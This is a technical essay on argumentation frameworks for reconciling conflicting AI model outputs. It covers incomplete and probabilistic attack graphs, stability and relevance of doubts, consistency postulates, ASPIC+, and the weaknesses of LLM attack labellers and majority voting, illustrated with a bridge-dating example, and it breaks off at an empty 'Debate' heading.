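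Two of the entries in the preferred column are no harder than the same questions about a fixed graph, because the quantifier over completions matches the one the question already starts with. Asking whether x is in some preferred extension means asking whether there is an admissible set containing x. Putting "there is a completion" in front only extends that search, so the problem stays in NP. Asking whether x is in every preferred extension has the form "for every set there is another set". Putting "for every completion" in front keeps that form, but putting "there is a completion" in front gives the question three alternating quantifiers, which places it in Σ₃ᵖ, one level above Π₂ᵖ.

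Baumeister and colleagues also built algorithms that use SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. One call to the solver is enough for the NP-complete and coNP-complete questions. For the harder ones, the algorithm proposes a candidate, looks for a counterexample, uses any it finds to rule out similar candidates, and tries again. The approach was effective in their experiments.

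### When more information cannot change the answer

Before resolving a doubt, a reviewer will want to know whether it could affect the answer. A claim is stable (in a sense unrelated to the stable semantics) if no further information can change its status. A Dutch police system for reports of online fraud uses stability to decide when to stop asking questions.

*Stability in Abstract Argumentation* starts from a current graph and a finite universe of arguments that might still be added. An argument is stable if it is accepted in every possible future graph or in none. The paper shows that this can be checked with an incomplete graph in which the current arguments are certain and the rest of the universe is uncertain. An argument is then stable if it is either necessarily accepted or not possibly accepted.

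By this definition, (a) is stable under grounded semantics because it is not accepted in either completion. *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* uses a finer definition, which requires an argument to have the same status in every completion. Argument (a) is not stable in this sense, because it is rejected in one completion and undecided in the other. The difference matters to someone who wants to know whether the newspaper's date has been refuted or is still in dispute.

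Either way, the guarantee covers only the listed doubts, so an output that nobody anticipated could still overturn a stable claim.

A cautious version of the grounded procedure can find some stable arguments quickly. It accepts an argument only if it has rejected all possible attackers, including the uncertain ones. It rejects an argument only if an accepted argument attacks it and both the attacker and the attack are certain to exist. In the bridge graph, the procedure accepts (d) and then stops. Any argument it accepts is also accepted in every completion that contains it. The procedure can miss an argument that survives however an uncertainty is resolved, but for a different reason in each case. *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* describes an earlier algorithm with the same trade-off, for arguments built from rules. That algorithm never wrongly reports stability but sometimes fails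 to detect it, and its running time grows with the square of the number of statements and rules.

### Which doubt to resolve first

If a claim is not stable, some of the doubts may still have no effect on it. Suppose the reviewer also wonders whether the plaque is a modern replacement, too weak to count against the newspaper. The attack of (b) on (a) is then uncertain as well, and there are four completions:

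| (d) attacks (c)? | (b) attacks (a)? | Grounded extension | Status of (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | {b, c, d} | accepted |
| no | no | {b, c, d} | accepted |
| yes | yes | {d} | undecided |
| yes | no | {a, d} | rejected |

Whether (b) is accepted depends only on the first column. A reviewer who starts by investigating the plaque could spend a week in the town archive and still not know whether to accept 1937. Rereading (c) and (d) might settle that in a minute. If (d) does not attack (c), every argument has its final status and the age of the plaque no longer matters. If (d) does attack (c), the plaque is worth investigating, because its age determines whether 1937 is undecided or rejected.

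Suppose that settling whether some uncertain arguments or attacks exist guarantees that x is accepted, however the rest are settled. If settling fewer of them would not guarantee this, each one settled is relevant to accepting x. *Finding Relevant Updates in Incomplete Argumentation Frameworks* (Odekerken, 2024) uses a simpler test that gives the same result. Adding an argument or attack is relevant if, for some way of settling everything else, x is accepted with it but not without it. Removing one is relevant if the reverse holds. The test also works for the other statuses. For example, the attack of (b) on (a) is irrelevant to accepting (b) but relevant to rejecting it.

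Under grounded semantics, deciding whether an element is relevant is NP-complete. To prove that an element is relevant, it is enough to give a completion in which changing only that element changes the status of x. An auditor can check this by running the grounded procedure twice. Odekerken's program searches for such completions and lists all the relevant changes, so the reviewer does not have to suggest them. For preferred semantics, *Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* places the problem in higher complexity classes, Σ₂ᵖ for membership in some extension and Σ₃ᵖ for membership in every extension.

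A relevant doubt may still turn out not to need resolving, as the plaque shows. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, call a doubt strongly relevant if a stable answer can't be reached without resolving it. They apply this to whether a given set of arguments is an extension. For example, nobody can settle whether {b, c, d} is the grounded extension without deciding whether (d) attacks (c). A reviewer can reasonably start with any strongly relevant doubts, since they can't be avoided.

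### One doubt behind several arguments

So far, each doubt could go either way regardless of the others. That assumption fails when several arguments rest on the same doubtful premise.

Return to the graph before (d) arrived, and suppose that the newspaper item may not exist. Both (a) and (c) depend on it, so a reviewer marks both as uncertain:

| Arguments present besides (b) | Status of (b) under grounded semantics |
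|---|---|
| (a) and (c) | accepted |
| neither | accepted |
| only (c) | accepted |
| only (a) | undecided |

Because of the last row, (b) is not necessarily accepted. But the two arguments are either both present or both absent, depending on whether the newspaper item exists, so the last two rows describe impossible situations. In the other two, (b) is accepted, so 1937 stands whether or not the item is real. A reviewer relying on the incomplete graph would look for a newspaper that makes no difference to the answer.

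The remedy is to add dependencies, which are rules about which uncertain elements can appear together. One kind requires that if certain arguments are present, at least one of some others is too. Here, it is enough to add two such rules, that (a) requires (c) and that (c) requires (a). Another kind requires at least one member of a group to be present, and a third prevents the members of a group from all appearing together. If a smudged word in the item is either "opened" or "begun", a rule of the third kind keeps both readings from appearing in the same completion. Together, the three kinds can pick out any set of completions the reviewer wants to keep.

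Merging graphs from different models can create impossible combinations too. Suppose one model's graph includes both the attack of (c) on (a) and the attack of (d) on (c), while another's includes neither. In both graphs, (b) is undecided. The merged graph also has a completion with only the first attack, and there (b) is accepted. A report that (b) is "possibly accepted" would describe a result found in neither model's graph. That result may still be right, since each model could be right about one attack. An auditor who only wants to know what follows from the models' own graphs should add a dependency that makes the two attacks either both present or both absent.

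### Doubts about premises and rules

In *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises*, Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2026) investigate how often such dependencies are needed. They use ASPIC+, a formalism that builds arguments from premises and rules and derives the attacks from them. They mark premises or rules as uncertain, rather than whole arguments, and examine which graphs can result.

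Two formalisms for expressing uncertainty can be compared by the sets of completions each can produce. One is at least as expressive as the other if it can reproduce every set the other can, possibly with the arguments renamed. The renaming must be the same in every completion. Otherwise, two sets could count as equivalent because their graphs have the same shapes, even though different arguments are accepted in them.

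Their results for ASPIC+ form a ladder, from least to most expressive:

1. Simple incomplete graphs, with uncertain arguments and no dependencies
2. ASPIC+ with uncertain premises
3. ASPIC+ with uncertain rules
4. Incomplete graphs with dependencies of the form "if these arguments are present, so is that one"
5. Incomplete graphs with all three kinds of dependency

Each step up allows sets of completions that the step below cannot produce. For example, uncertain rules can produce a set that simple incomplete graphs cannot. Suppose the premise p is certain, the rule from p to q is uncertain, and the rule from q to r is certain. Here p could be that a newspaper item gives the date 1932, q that the bridge opened that year, and r that its centenary is in 2032. If the uncertain rule holds, there are arguments for p, q and r; otherwise, there is only the argument for p. A simple incomplete graph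 would have to mark the arguments for q and r as uncertain, and would then also allow the argument for q without the one for r.

Uncertain rules can represent more patterns of uncertainty than uncertain premises can, because in ASPIC+ a premise is itself an argument. Suppose that two arguments both depend on a third, and that each of the two can also be absent on its own. Three uncertain rules can produce this pattern. With uncertain premises, each of the two dependent arguments would need its own extra premise, which would appear in the graph as an additional argument.

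The proof that rules can reproduce everything premises can is limited because it allows any ranking of arguments by strength, whereas ASPIC+ usually derives the ranking from the strength of an argument's rules and premises. The proof's construction fails for two popular ways of deriving the ranking, though it works when all arguments are equally strong.

The main lesson for an auditor is that independent doubts about premises or rules do not become independent doubts about arguments. A simple graph can still give some reliable answers if its completions include every one that is really possible, even if they also include impossible ones. If an argument is accepted in all of the graph's completions, or in none of them, the same holds across the possible completions, so findings of stability can be trusted. But an argument accepted in only some of the graph's completions may be accepted only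 in impossible ones, and an argument that is necessarily accepted may not be identified as such, as happened with (b). Even the findings of stability become unreliable if the reviewer marks one argument as uncertain and overlooks another that rests on the same premise.

A more direct solution is to record the doubtful premises and generate the arguments from them. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues study stability and relevance in ASPIC+ itself in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*. The reviewer can then be told to check whether the newspaper item exists, which is more useful than a list of uncertain arguments.

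The ladder does not cover the doubt about whether (d) attacks (c). Proietti and Yuste-Ginel prove that uncertainty about premises and rules affects which arguments exist, but never whether two existing arguments attack each other. Uncertain attacks come from doubts about which statements contradict each other or which argument is stronger, and Proietti and Yuste-Ginel leave both for later work. These doubts may well be the more common ones with AI outputs, since someone has to decide whether two pieces of text conflict.

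### Putting probabilities on the graphs

One can separate remote doubts from serious ones by giving each argument a probability of existing, and each attack a probability of existing if both its arguments do. Robinson (2021) calls this the constellations approach in *Value of Information for Argumentation based Intelligence Analysis*. The epistemic approach instead uses probabilities for belief in an argument rather than for its presence in the graph.

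If all the uncertainties are independent, the probability of a graph G is a product of four parts:

- P(x) for each argument x in G
- 1 − P(x) for each argument x left out of G
- P(r) for each attack r in G
- 1 − P(r) for each attack r left out of G although both its arguments are in G

The probability that an argument is accepted is the sum of the probabilities of the graphs in which it is accepted. In the earlier example, the attack of (c) on (a) and the attack of (d) on (c) each have a 70% probability of being real. With everything else certain, (b) is accepted under grounded semantics only if the first attack is real and the second is not. The probability of this is 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% if the two attacks are independent, and anywhere from 0% to 30% if they are not.

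The 21% is the probability that (b) is accepted in the correct graph, not the probability that the bridge opened in 1937. In the other 79% of cases, (a) and (b) are both undecided, and 1937 may still be the right year.

Assuming independence can also make a certain conclusion look uncertain. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the newspaper item exists, and (d) has not yet arrived. Treating (a) and (c) as independent, each with a 60% probability, gives a 24% chance (0.6 × 0.4) that (a) exists without (c), which is impossible. The calculated chance that (b) is accepted is then 76%, when it should be 100%.

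Fully describing the dependencies would require a probability for every completion. For 20 uncertain attacks, that means 1,048,575 numbers (the last one follows because they must add up to 1), compared with 20 if the attacks are independent. Attaching the probability to the shared premise takes far fewer numbers, but someone has to identify that premise first.

The number of graphs also makes the calculation difficult. Robinson notes that for large graphs, the usual solution is to draw random graphs and count how many of them the argument is accepted in. With 10,000 independent draws, the estimate will usually be within one percentage point of the exact answer for the given probabilities. But sampling can't prove that an argument is necessarily accepted, since it may miss a rare graph in which the argument is not accepted.

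With these numbers, a reviewer can rank the relevant doubts. Robinson proposes that intelligence analysts value a piece of information by how much it changes the conclusion, but warns against rewarding information for moving the result toward a chosen conclusion, because that introduces confirmation bias.

Suppose the attack of (c) on (a) is 95% likely to be real and the attack of (d) on (c) is 50% likely, independently. Argument (b) then has a 47.5% chance of acceptance. Checking the attack of (d) on (c) would move that chance to either 95% or zero, a change of 47.5 points in both cases. Checking the attack of (c) on (a) would probably raise it only to 50%, with a small chance of dropping it to zero, for an average change of 4.75 points. By this measure, the first check is ten times as valuable as the second.

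## What a fixed attack relation assumes, and where learned models break it

A reviewer can mark an attack as uncertain only after thinking of it. One person can consider every pair among four outputs about a bridge. With fifty outputs, there are 2,450 possible attacks between different arguments, so a language model often has to identify which ones to include. The attack labeller is the person or model that does this.

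The grounded and preferred semantics take the labeller's arrows as given. Their results can be relied on only if:

1. every conflict is between two arguments, which either conflict or don't;
2. no attack is missing;
3. every arrow points the right way;
4. the arrows depend on what the arguments mean, however someone worded them;
5. adding or removing an argument leaves the arrows among the others unchanged.

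A learned labeller can fail on every point, and the first can fail even if the labeller makes no mistakes.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose three outputs describe two quantities, A and B. One gives A as 6, another gives B as 5, and the third gives their total as 10. At least one is wrong, but no two conflict. For example, A can be 6 and the total 10 if B is 4. A labeller that compares the outputs in pairs therefore correctly finds no attack between any two.

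With no arrows in the graph, the grounded extension and the only preferred extension both contain all three outputs. Every other semantics described so far gives the same result. An auditor who checks the certificate finds that each argument is numbered 1 and has no attackers, so the proof passes. Marking some arrows as uncertain would not help, because no arrow between two of these outputs would be correct.

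Checking groups of three instead of pairs would still miss contradictions that only appear in larger groups. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example equivalent to a ring of lamps. For each pair of neighboring lamps, one claim describes the two as being in the same state or in different states. If an odd number of pairs are described as different, the claims cannot all be true, because following them around the ring would put the first lamp in the opposite state. If any one claim is removed, the rest can all be true, so with 30 lamps, a check of any 29 claims would find nothing wrong.

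Song, Son and Lee (2025), in *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks*, compared checking sentences for consistency in pairs with checking the whole set at once. One of their examples says that a train arrives at 8 or at 9, that it does not arrive at 8, and that it does not arrive at 9. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. On sets like this, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.493 when it compared pairs and 0.710 when it read the whole set. (The score runs from 0 to 1 and gives consistent and inconsistent sets equal weight. Calling every set inconsistent would score 0.416.) Newer models may do better, but comparing pairs cannot reveal a conflict that exists only among three or more sentences.

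Comparing pairs also did badly on a second dataset, in which every inconsistent set does contain a conflicting pair. It scored 0.566, while checking whole sets scored 0.926. The pairwise method tended to call too many sets inconsistent, because one wrongly flagged pair is enough to make a set count as inconsistent. Thirty claims form 435 pairs, so a labeller that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pairs would find about four false conflicts among them.

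Reading a whole set of claims can show that some of them conflict without showing which ones. QXR, a program by He and colleagues, uses a language model to check whether a group of claims is consistent. If the check fails, QXR narrows the group to a smallest set of claims that cannot all be true. It then removes a few claims so that no such set remains. When asked to clean up lists of about 30 claims in a single request, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 57% of the claims it should have kept, compared with 97% when using QXR. On another benchmark, the single request did slightly better, with 98% against 96% for QXR.

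The planted conflicts in the first benchmark are all between two claims, so the gain there is little evidence of how well the method handles three-way conflicts. For an auditor, the small conflicting sets are probably more useful than the cleaned list. Removing a claim restores consistency whether or not the claim was true, and He and colleagues warn that this can suppress valid minority evidence.

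### Consistency postulates

Logicians found the same failure long before anyone used language models as labellers. Caminada and Amgoud (2007), in *On the evaluation of argumentation formalisms*, give the example of John, who wears what looks like a wedding ring and so is probably married. He also often stays out late with his friends, so he is probably a bachelor. Married men always have a wife, and bachelors never do. In several published systems, the arguments "John has a wife" and "John has no wife" attack each other. The grounded extension still contains both "John is married" and "John is a bachelor", because nothing attacks either of them.

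To rule this out, they propose three postulates. These use the distinction between strict rules, which hold without exception, and defeasible rules, which usually hold. The postulates apply to the conclusions of each extension and to the conclusions that all extensions share:

- **Direct consistency:** the conclusions never include both a statement and its negation.
- **Closure:** the conclusions include everything that follows from them by strict rules.
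- **Indirect consistency:** applying the strict rules to the conclusions never produces a contradiction.

The accepted outputs about A, B and their total satisfy direct consistency, since none is the negation of another. But if addition is a strict rule, the first two outputs, 6 and 5, imply a total of 11, so a reader who trusts the set cannot safely add them. The set then violates closure because it omits 11, and it violates indirect consistency because 11 contradicts the third output.

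The repair is to construct the missing arguments. If A is 6 and B is 5, the total is not 10. The same rule also works in other directions, which is called transposition: if A is 6 and the total is 10, B is not 5. This gives three new arguments:

| New argument | Relies on | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The total is not 10 | A is 6, B is 5 | The total is 10 |
| B is not 5 | A is 6, the total is 10 | B is 5 |
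| A is not 6 | B is 5, the total is 10 | A is 6 |

Each new argument also attacks the other two, because they rely on the output it denies. The grounded extension now contains none of the three outputs, and each of the three preferred extensions keeps two outputs and drops the third. This correctly shows that at least one output is wrong and that the graph is not enough to identify which.

The direction of the new attacks matters. A labeller that looks for contradictions would also let "the total is 10" attack "the total is not 10", and likewise for the others. The three outputs could then defend themselves, and the set of all three would again be a preferred extension. Caminada and Amgoud prevent this by allowing a rebuttal only against a conclusion that comes from a defeasible rule. Here the opposing conclusions come from addition, which is strict, so the outputs can't attack them.

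Amgoud and Besnard (2013), in *Logical limits of abstract argumentation frameworks*, prove more generally that in most familiar logics, an attack relation that always runs both ways cannot guarantee consistent extensions if some conflict needs more than two statements. They assume that arguments attack each other only when their premises are jointly inconsistent. An attack relation that targets premises can guarantee consistency. So Dung's framework can handle such conflicts, but a list of contradictory pairs is the wrong input for it.

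Adding every rule of classical logic would allow attacks on unrelated arguments. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the arguments for 1932 and 1937 could combine to attack an argument about the height of the bridge. Transposition adds fewer rules and leaves out the one that allows this.

### The same objection in other words

Suppose that a second model restates (c) as c′, "The 1932 item is about the beginning of building work". Since (d) rejects this reading of the item, it should attack both versions. The labeller finds the attack of c′ on (a) but misses the attack of (d) on c′:

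```
d ---> c ---> a <---> b
              ^
              |
              c'
```

If the missing arrow were included, the grounded extension would be {d}, and the dispute over the year would remain open. Without it, nothing attacks c′, so c′ defeats (a), and (b) is accepted. The grounded extension becomes {b, c′, d}, which is now also the only preferred extension, and the answer is 1937. The system has rejected (c) but accepted its paraphrase, c′. Two versions of one argument should have the same status, so an auditor can look for pairs that don't.

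If the labeller had found the attack of (d) on c′ but missed the attack of c′ on (a), the mistake would have been harmless, because the grounded extension would still be {d}. So we can't tell from a labeller's accuracy on individual arrows how many answers will be wrong. An incomplete graph that marked the arrow from (d) to c′ as uncertain would show that the year depends on it, but someone would first have to suspect that the arrow was missing.

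Repetition makes the problem worse. Suppose the labeller recognizes each attack by (d) 90% of the time, independently for each version of (c). With five versions, the chance that it finds all five attacks is 59%, and one miss is enough to produce 1937. A model can therefore win by rewording an argument that would have lost if stated once. The misses are probably not independent, so the chance of finding all five may be higher.

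One could merge paraphrases before drawing the arrows, but then a model has to judge which outputs mean the same thing. If c′ added that the bridge was still unfinished in 1935, merging it with (c) would lose evidence that (d) does not address.

How a model divides a text into arguments also affects which claims are kept. Amgoud and Besnard give the example of one source saying that the day is sunny, and another saying that it is not sunny and the temperature is 18 degrees. If the second report is treated as a single statement, the dispute about the sun also removes the temperature, which nobody disputed. Splitting the report into two statements keeps the temperature.

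A labeller can also find an attack that isn't there. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026), a language model read that a sales associate accused a girl of stealing and treated "girl steals" as a fact stated in the text. Human judges marked this wrong. Similarly, a labeller might draw an attack between "A columnist insisted that the bridge opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1937", even though both can be true.

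### Copies and shared mistakes

Under grounded and preferred semantics, exact copies of an argument add no weight. If ten models repeat the newspaper's date, and the labeller gives all ten outputs the same attackers and targets, they all receive the same status, and every other argument keeps the status it would have if only one model had given that date. This is an advantage over voting when models tend to repeat one another's mistakes, as in Chejarla's experiments with different model families.

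But the protection works only if the labeller treats copies alike, and c′ shows that it may not. The labeller may also have been trained on much of the same text as the models it judges. If it shares the misreading behind (c), it may not recognize (d) as a serious objection, and would then miss the attack on every copy of (c).

A second labeller is not always an independent check. In the case of the accused girl, the researchers also used a model trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. It made the same mistake as the first labeller, judging that "girl steals" followed from the accusation. He and colleagues suggest that using a diverse set of models as judges may help, but leave this for later work.

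### When another argument changes an arrow

Suppose a new output, (e), is that trains first crossed the bridge in 1932 and cars in 1937, which would make (a) and (b) both right. A labeller given only (a) and (b) will probably draw attacks in both directions. If it is also given (e), it may draw none. Adding (e) would then remove both attacks between (a) and (b), but Dung's framework assumes that those attacks are fixed.

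Additional information can also create a conflict. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) includes a category of conditional contradictions, which involve three documents, so comparing only two of them may miss the conflict.

In *Revisiting Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Modgil reviews frameworks in which an argument can attack an attack. For instance, Bob has offers for Gstaad and Cuba, and each is an argument against taking the other. He prefers Gstaad because he likes skiing, and this third argument attacks the arrow from Cuba to Gstaad. In the bridge case, (e) could attack both arrows between (a) and (b). The record would then show why those arrows had no effect, and what would happen if someone refuted (e).

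Without such a device, a designer has to choose how much the labeller sees. Labelling each pair separately keeps the other arrows fixed when a new output arrives, but misses the effect of (e). Labelling everything together can capture that effect, but any change to the list may alter unrelated arrows. He and colleagues warn that language models' judgments of consistency can be "noisy, prompt-sensitive, or non-monotonic". Non-monotonic here means that a model may judge a group of claims inconsistent but a larger group containing it consistent, which is logically impossible.

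This affects how an auditor contests an argument. To see whether (c) matters, the auditor can delete it and recompute the result with the stored arrows. If the labeller draws a new graph instead, a different result may come from a changed arrow elsewhere, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the result had depended on (c).

### Degree and direction

People often disagree about whether two sentences conflict. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) uses 275 sentence pairs, each labelled by 100 people, for which "contradiction" was the most common label. No pair got a unanimous verdict, and on average 62% of people chose "contradiction". For example, 70 people saw a contradiction between "The National Football League semifinals are set" and "They were unable to disclose when the dates would be set". These examples are contentious, so ordinary outputs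 might divide people less. An attack arrow doesn't record whether 62 or 100 out of 100 people would draw it.

People who agree that two arguments conflict may still disagree about which one attacks the other. Logical contradiction has no direction, so a model trained to detect it does not identify the attacker. If the labeller reversed the attack of (d) on (c), the grounded extension would change from {d} to {b, c}, and the answer would again be 1937. Some systems let the more credible source attack the less credible one, but an unreliable source can still raise a sound objection to a reliable one.

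Prakken and de Winter, in *Abstraction in Argumentation*, show how hard it can be to justify an attack, using a published example with two arguments about a patient. The first is that the patient has a cold, based on the symptoms, and it has a probability of 0.9. The second is that influenza is an option because it is common at the moment, and it has a probability of 0.1. The influenza argument attacks the cold argument, but the cold argument does not attack the influenza argument. The probability of an argument is supposed to be the probability that its premises are true.

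The influenza argument may undercut the step from the symptoms to a cold. That would explain the single arrow, but the premises of both arguments would then be certain, so the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 would make no sense. Alternatively, the numbers may mean that 90% of patients with these symptoms have a cold, and that 10% have influenza when it is common. The two conclusions then contradict each other, so each argument attacks the other unless the more specific figure, 10%, takes priority. That figure also implies that 90% of these patients do not have influenza, which gives a third argument that defeats the influenza argument. Under either reading, the probabilities or the graph must change for the example to make sense.

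Prakken and de Winter think this illustrates the danger of turning ordinary language directly into a graph without a theory of what the arguments contain. A language model does the same when it reads two outputs and draws an arrow between them. Prakken and de Winter also warn that an abstract theory may rely on assumptions that do not hold for many real arguments. For instance, one theory rates an argument higher if it has more defenders, but a single defender that nobody can attack may be worth more than two that are open to attack.

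### Is the abstraction to blame?

Caminada and Wu object in *On the Limitations of Abstract Argumentation* that a semantics selects acceptable sets "blindly", without using the arguments' contents, so that step alone cannot ensure that the conclusions make sense together.

In their example, John, Mary and Suzy each want to ride a two-seat tandem. If the graph includes, for each person, an argument that they have no seat because the other two do, then two people get seats in each preferred extension. But suppose someone ranks happiness above all other values and deletes any attack by a lower-ranked argument on a higher-ranked one. The arguments for riding promote happiness, so they lose their attackers. With a suitable ranking of the remaining arguments, the only preferred extension contains the arguments for seating all three people and the argument that Suzy has no seat.

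They argue that researchers should start with a complete system of reasons and conclusions and derive the abstract version from it. An extension of Dung's theory designed only at the level of the graph may not work for any actual kind of argument.

The defense is that the abstract step was never meant to be the whole method. *Rationality Postulates* describes Dung's arguments as "abstract, not atomic", meaning that they have an internal structure that the semantics ignores. Caminada and Amgoud's repair also supports this defense, because it changed how arguments and attacks are built and left Dung's semantics as it was.

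Abstraction also has a practical advantage for auditing. Someone who knows nothing about bridges can verify that {d} is the grounded extension, so any remaining error must be in the graph. Prakken and de Winter themselves consider abstraction indispensable if it is combined with an account of the arguments' structure, and they say that in realistic applications the original arguments and their context will always be available for inspection. This is only partly true of AI outputs, because what led the model to produce the text may not be available.

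### Deriving attacks from premises and rules

Structured argumentation, the main reply to these criticisms, derives the attacks instead of asking a labeller for them. In ASPIC+, an argument is a tree that starts from premises and applies a strict or defeasible rule at each step. Every intermediate conclusion is supported by a smaller argument, called a subargument. An attack on a subargument is also an attack on every argument that contains it.

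ASPIC+ keeps Pollock's rebutting and undercutting attacks but allows them only against defeasible rules. It adds undermining attacks, which contradict a premise that the system treats as open to dispute.

For the bridge, (a) uses a defeasible rule that a bridge usually opened in the year a newspaper item connects with it, and (b) uses a similar rule for plaques. Under a strict rule, a bridge has only one opening year. Extending (a) with this strict rule gives an argument that the bridge did not open in 1937, which rebuts (b). Extending (b) in the same way gives an argument that rebuts (a).

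Suppose (c) starts from the premise that the item mentions workmen on the site. A defeasible rule leads to the conclusion that the item reports the start of construction, and a further step leads to the conclusion that the newspaper rule does not apply. So (c) undercuts (a), and the attack is one-way.

The direction of the conflict between (c) and (d) depends on the conclusion of (d). If the conclusion is that mentioning workmen is no reason to think construction was just starting, (d) undercuts (c). If it is that the item does not report the start of construction, (d) rebuts part of (c), and that part rebuts (d) in return, so the grounded extension no longer contains (d). ASPIC+ does not determine which reading is right, but the record shows which one the system used.

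If (c) and c′ have the same premise and rules, they are the same argument and (d) attacks it only once, so the paraphrase causes no trouble. The three-way conflict about A, B and their total is also covered if the strict rules include addition and its transpositions.

Preferences then determine which attacks succeed, except that an undercut always succeeds. Undermining and rebutting attacks normally fail if the attacking argument is weaker than the part it attacks, regardless of how it compares with the whole argument. In *Some reflections on two current trends in formal argumentation*, Prakken shows why this matters with an example that fits the bridge.

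Suppose that newspapers outrank plaques, so the argument for 1932 defeats the argument for 1937. In a third argument, the plaque supports the conclusion that the bridge opened in 1937, which in turn supports the conclusion that the town will celebrate the centenary in 2037. The system ranks each argument by its last rule, and the rule that towns celebrate centenaries outranks the rules about newspapers and plaques. If the system compares whole arguments, the newspaper argument is too weak to defeat the centenary argument, so the system would reject 1937 as the opening year and still accept a centenary in 2037. ASPIC+ compares the newspaper argument with the part of the centenary argument about 1937, so the centenary argument fails too.

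In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences*, Modgil and Prakken (2018) prove that a general version of the framework satisfies the consistency and closure postulates under certain assumptions. The proof covers the step from premises, rules and preferences to conclusions, but when the arguments come from AI outputs, a model usually has to extract those inputs from text first.

### The uncertainty moves to extraction

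One passage can support several extractions. Prakken and de Winter discuss three statements about a car: Alex's battery is not working, so the car will halt; but someone changed the battery today, so it is working; but the garage was closed today, so nobody changed the battery. If each "but" is a one-way attack, every semantics described so far accepts that the car will halt. If all the premises are open to attack, "the battery is not working" also attacks the conclusion that it is working, and "someone changed the battery" attacks the conclusion that nobody did. Some preferred extensions then leave out the argument that the car will halt. Both versions follow the definitions of ASPIC+, and the text does not determine which is right.

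A similar choice arises when several arguments attack together. Modgil considers the claim that Joe did not hammer a nail into Jack's antique coffee table, because Joe has no arms. The arguments against it are that Joe dislikes Jack and that there is a nail in the table. The argument from Joe's missing arms can attack back if a defeasible rule leads from these two facts to his guilt, but not if the rule is strict. Modgil suggests asking the users which rule they had in mind. One could ask a model the same question, but its reply would be a new output and might not describe the reasoning behind the old one.

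Wrongly marking a rule as strict is especially serious because no argument can attack the application of a strict rule. For example, if output (e) is right, the rule that a bridge has only one opening year is false and will create a conflict wherever the system uses it. Output (e) could undercut the rule only if the rule were defeasible.

Translating "usually" into ordinary logic causes errors too. Prakken criticizes a published attempt to formalize the idea that experts are normally truthful, except when they have vested interests. The formalization has two rules, that all experts are truthful and that experts with vested interests are not. Together these imply that no expert has vested interests, so the system could not describe the case the exception was for. A model that extracts rules from text can make the same mistake, and each rule would look sensible on its own.

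The extracted statements also need a common vocabulary. If the system treats "opened in 1937" and "inaugurated in 1937" as different statements, it may miss a conflict with 1932. The paraphrase problem also returns if a model words the conclusions of (c) and c′ differently, because (d) may then attack only one of them.

Still, an extracted rule is easier to contest than an arrow in the attack graph. A reviewer can dispute the rule that a bridge has only one opening year, and correcting it removes every conflict that depended on it. A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one. If the model never extracts the rule that the total must equal A plus B, ASPIC+ finds no conflict and again accepts that A is 6, B is 5 and their total is 10.

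## Other ways to reconcile conflicting answers, and the record each leaves

Much of voting's appeal is that nobody has to draw the attacks, as in an argument graph, or extract the rules, as in structured argumentation.

### Voting

The usual method, self-consistency, samples several answers from one model, each with its own written reasoning, and returns the most common answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) reported significant gains on arithmetic and commonsense questions, mostly from the first 5 or 10 samples.

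Voting works when the right answer is the model's most likely one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that when the most likely answer is wrong, more samples only reinforce it. Voting also works better when wrong answers differ from one another, but reasoning makes them more likely to match. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two open models with reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers from the larger model to the same problem matched 49% of the time with reasoning and 30% without. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. None of 280 combinations of confidence-weighting method, model and benchmark reliably beat a plain majority vote.

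Different models can also vote, but if all of them are wrong, no method that picks one of their answers can be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 5.2% of problems in a mathematics benchmark. An argument graph that contains only the models' answers has the same limit, although it can leave the question undecided.

More often, a model gives the right answer but is outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, the best single model on 90.5%, and at least one model on 98.4%.

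Voting among attack labellers has the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If k judges make errors with an average correlation of φ, they are equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) independent votes. With φ at 0.391, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18. Even when they were unanimous, they matched the majority of human annotators only 90.9% of the time. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and in about half of those errors they reported a contradiction where most annotators had not. Voting among labellers would therefore still add attacks that don't belong in the graph.

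Separate votes on related questions can also produce a set of answers that no voter gave. Suppose three runs of a model report A, B and their total:

| | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Run 2 | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Run 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Majority | 6 | 5 | 10 |

Self-consistency votes on each question separately, so the majority answers can contradict one another even when the answers within each run are consistent. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) identify this weakness in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*.

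An auditor can recount the votes and see how many would have to change to alter the result. If someone shows that run 2 misread its source, the auditor can remove that vote, but the tally doesn't show whether the other runs misread it too.

### Debate

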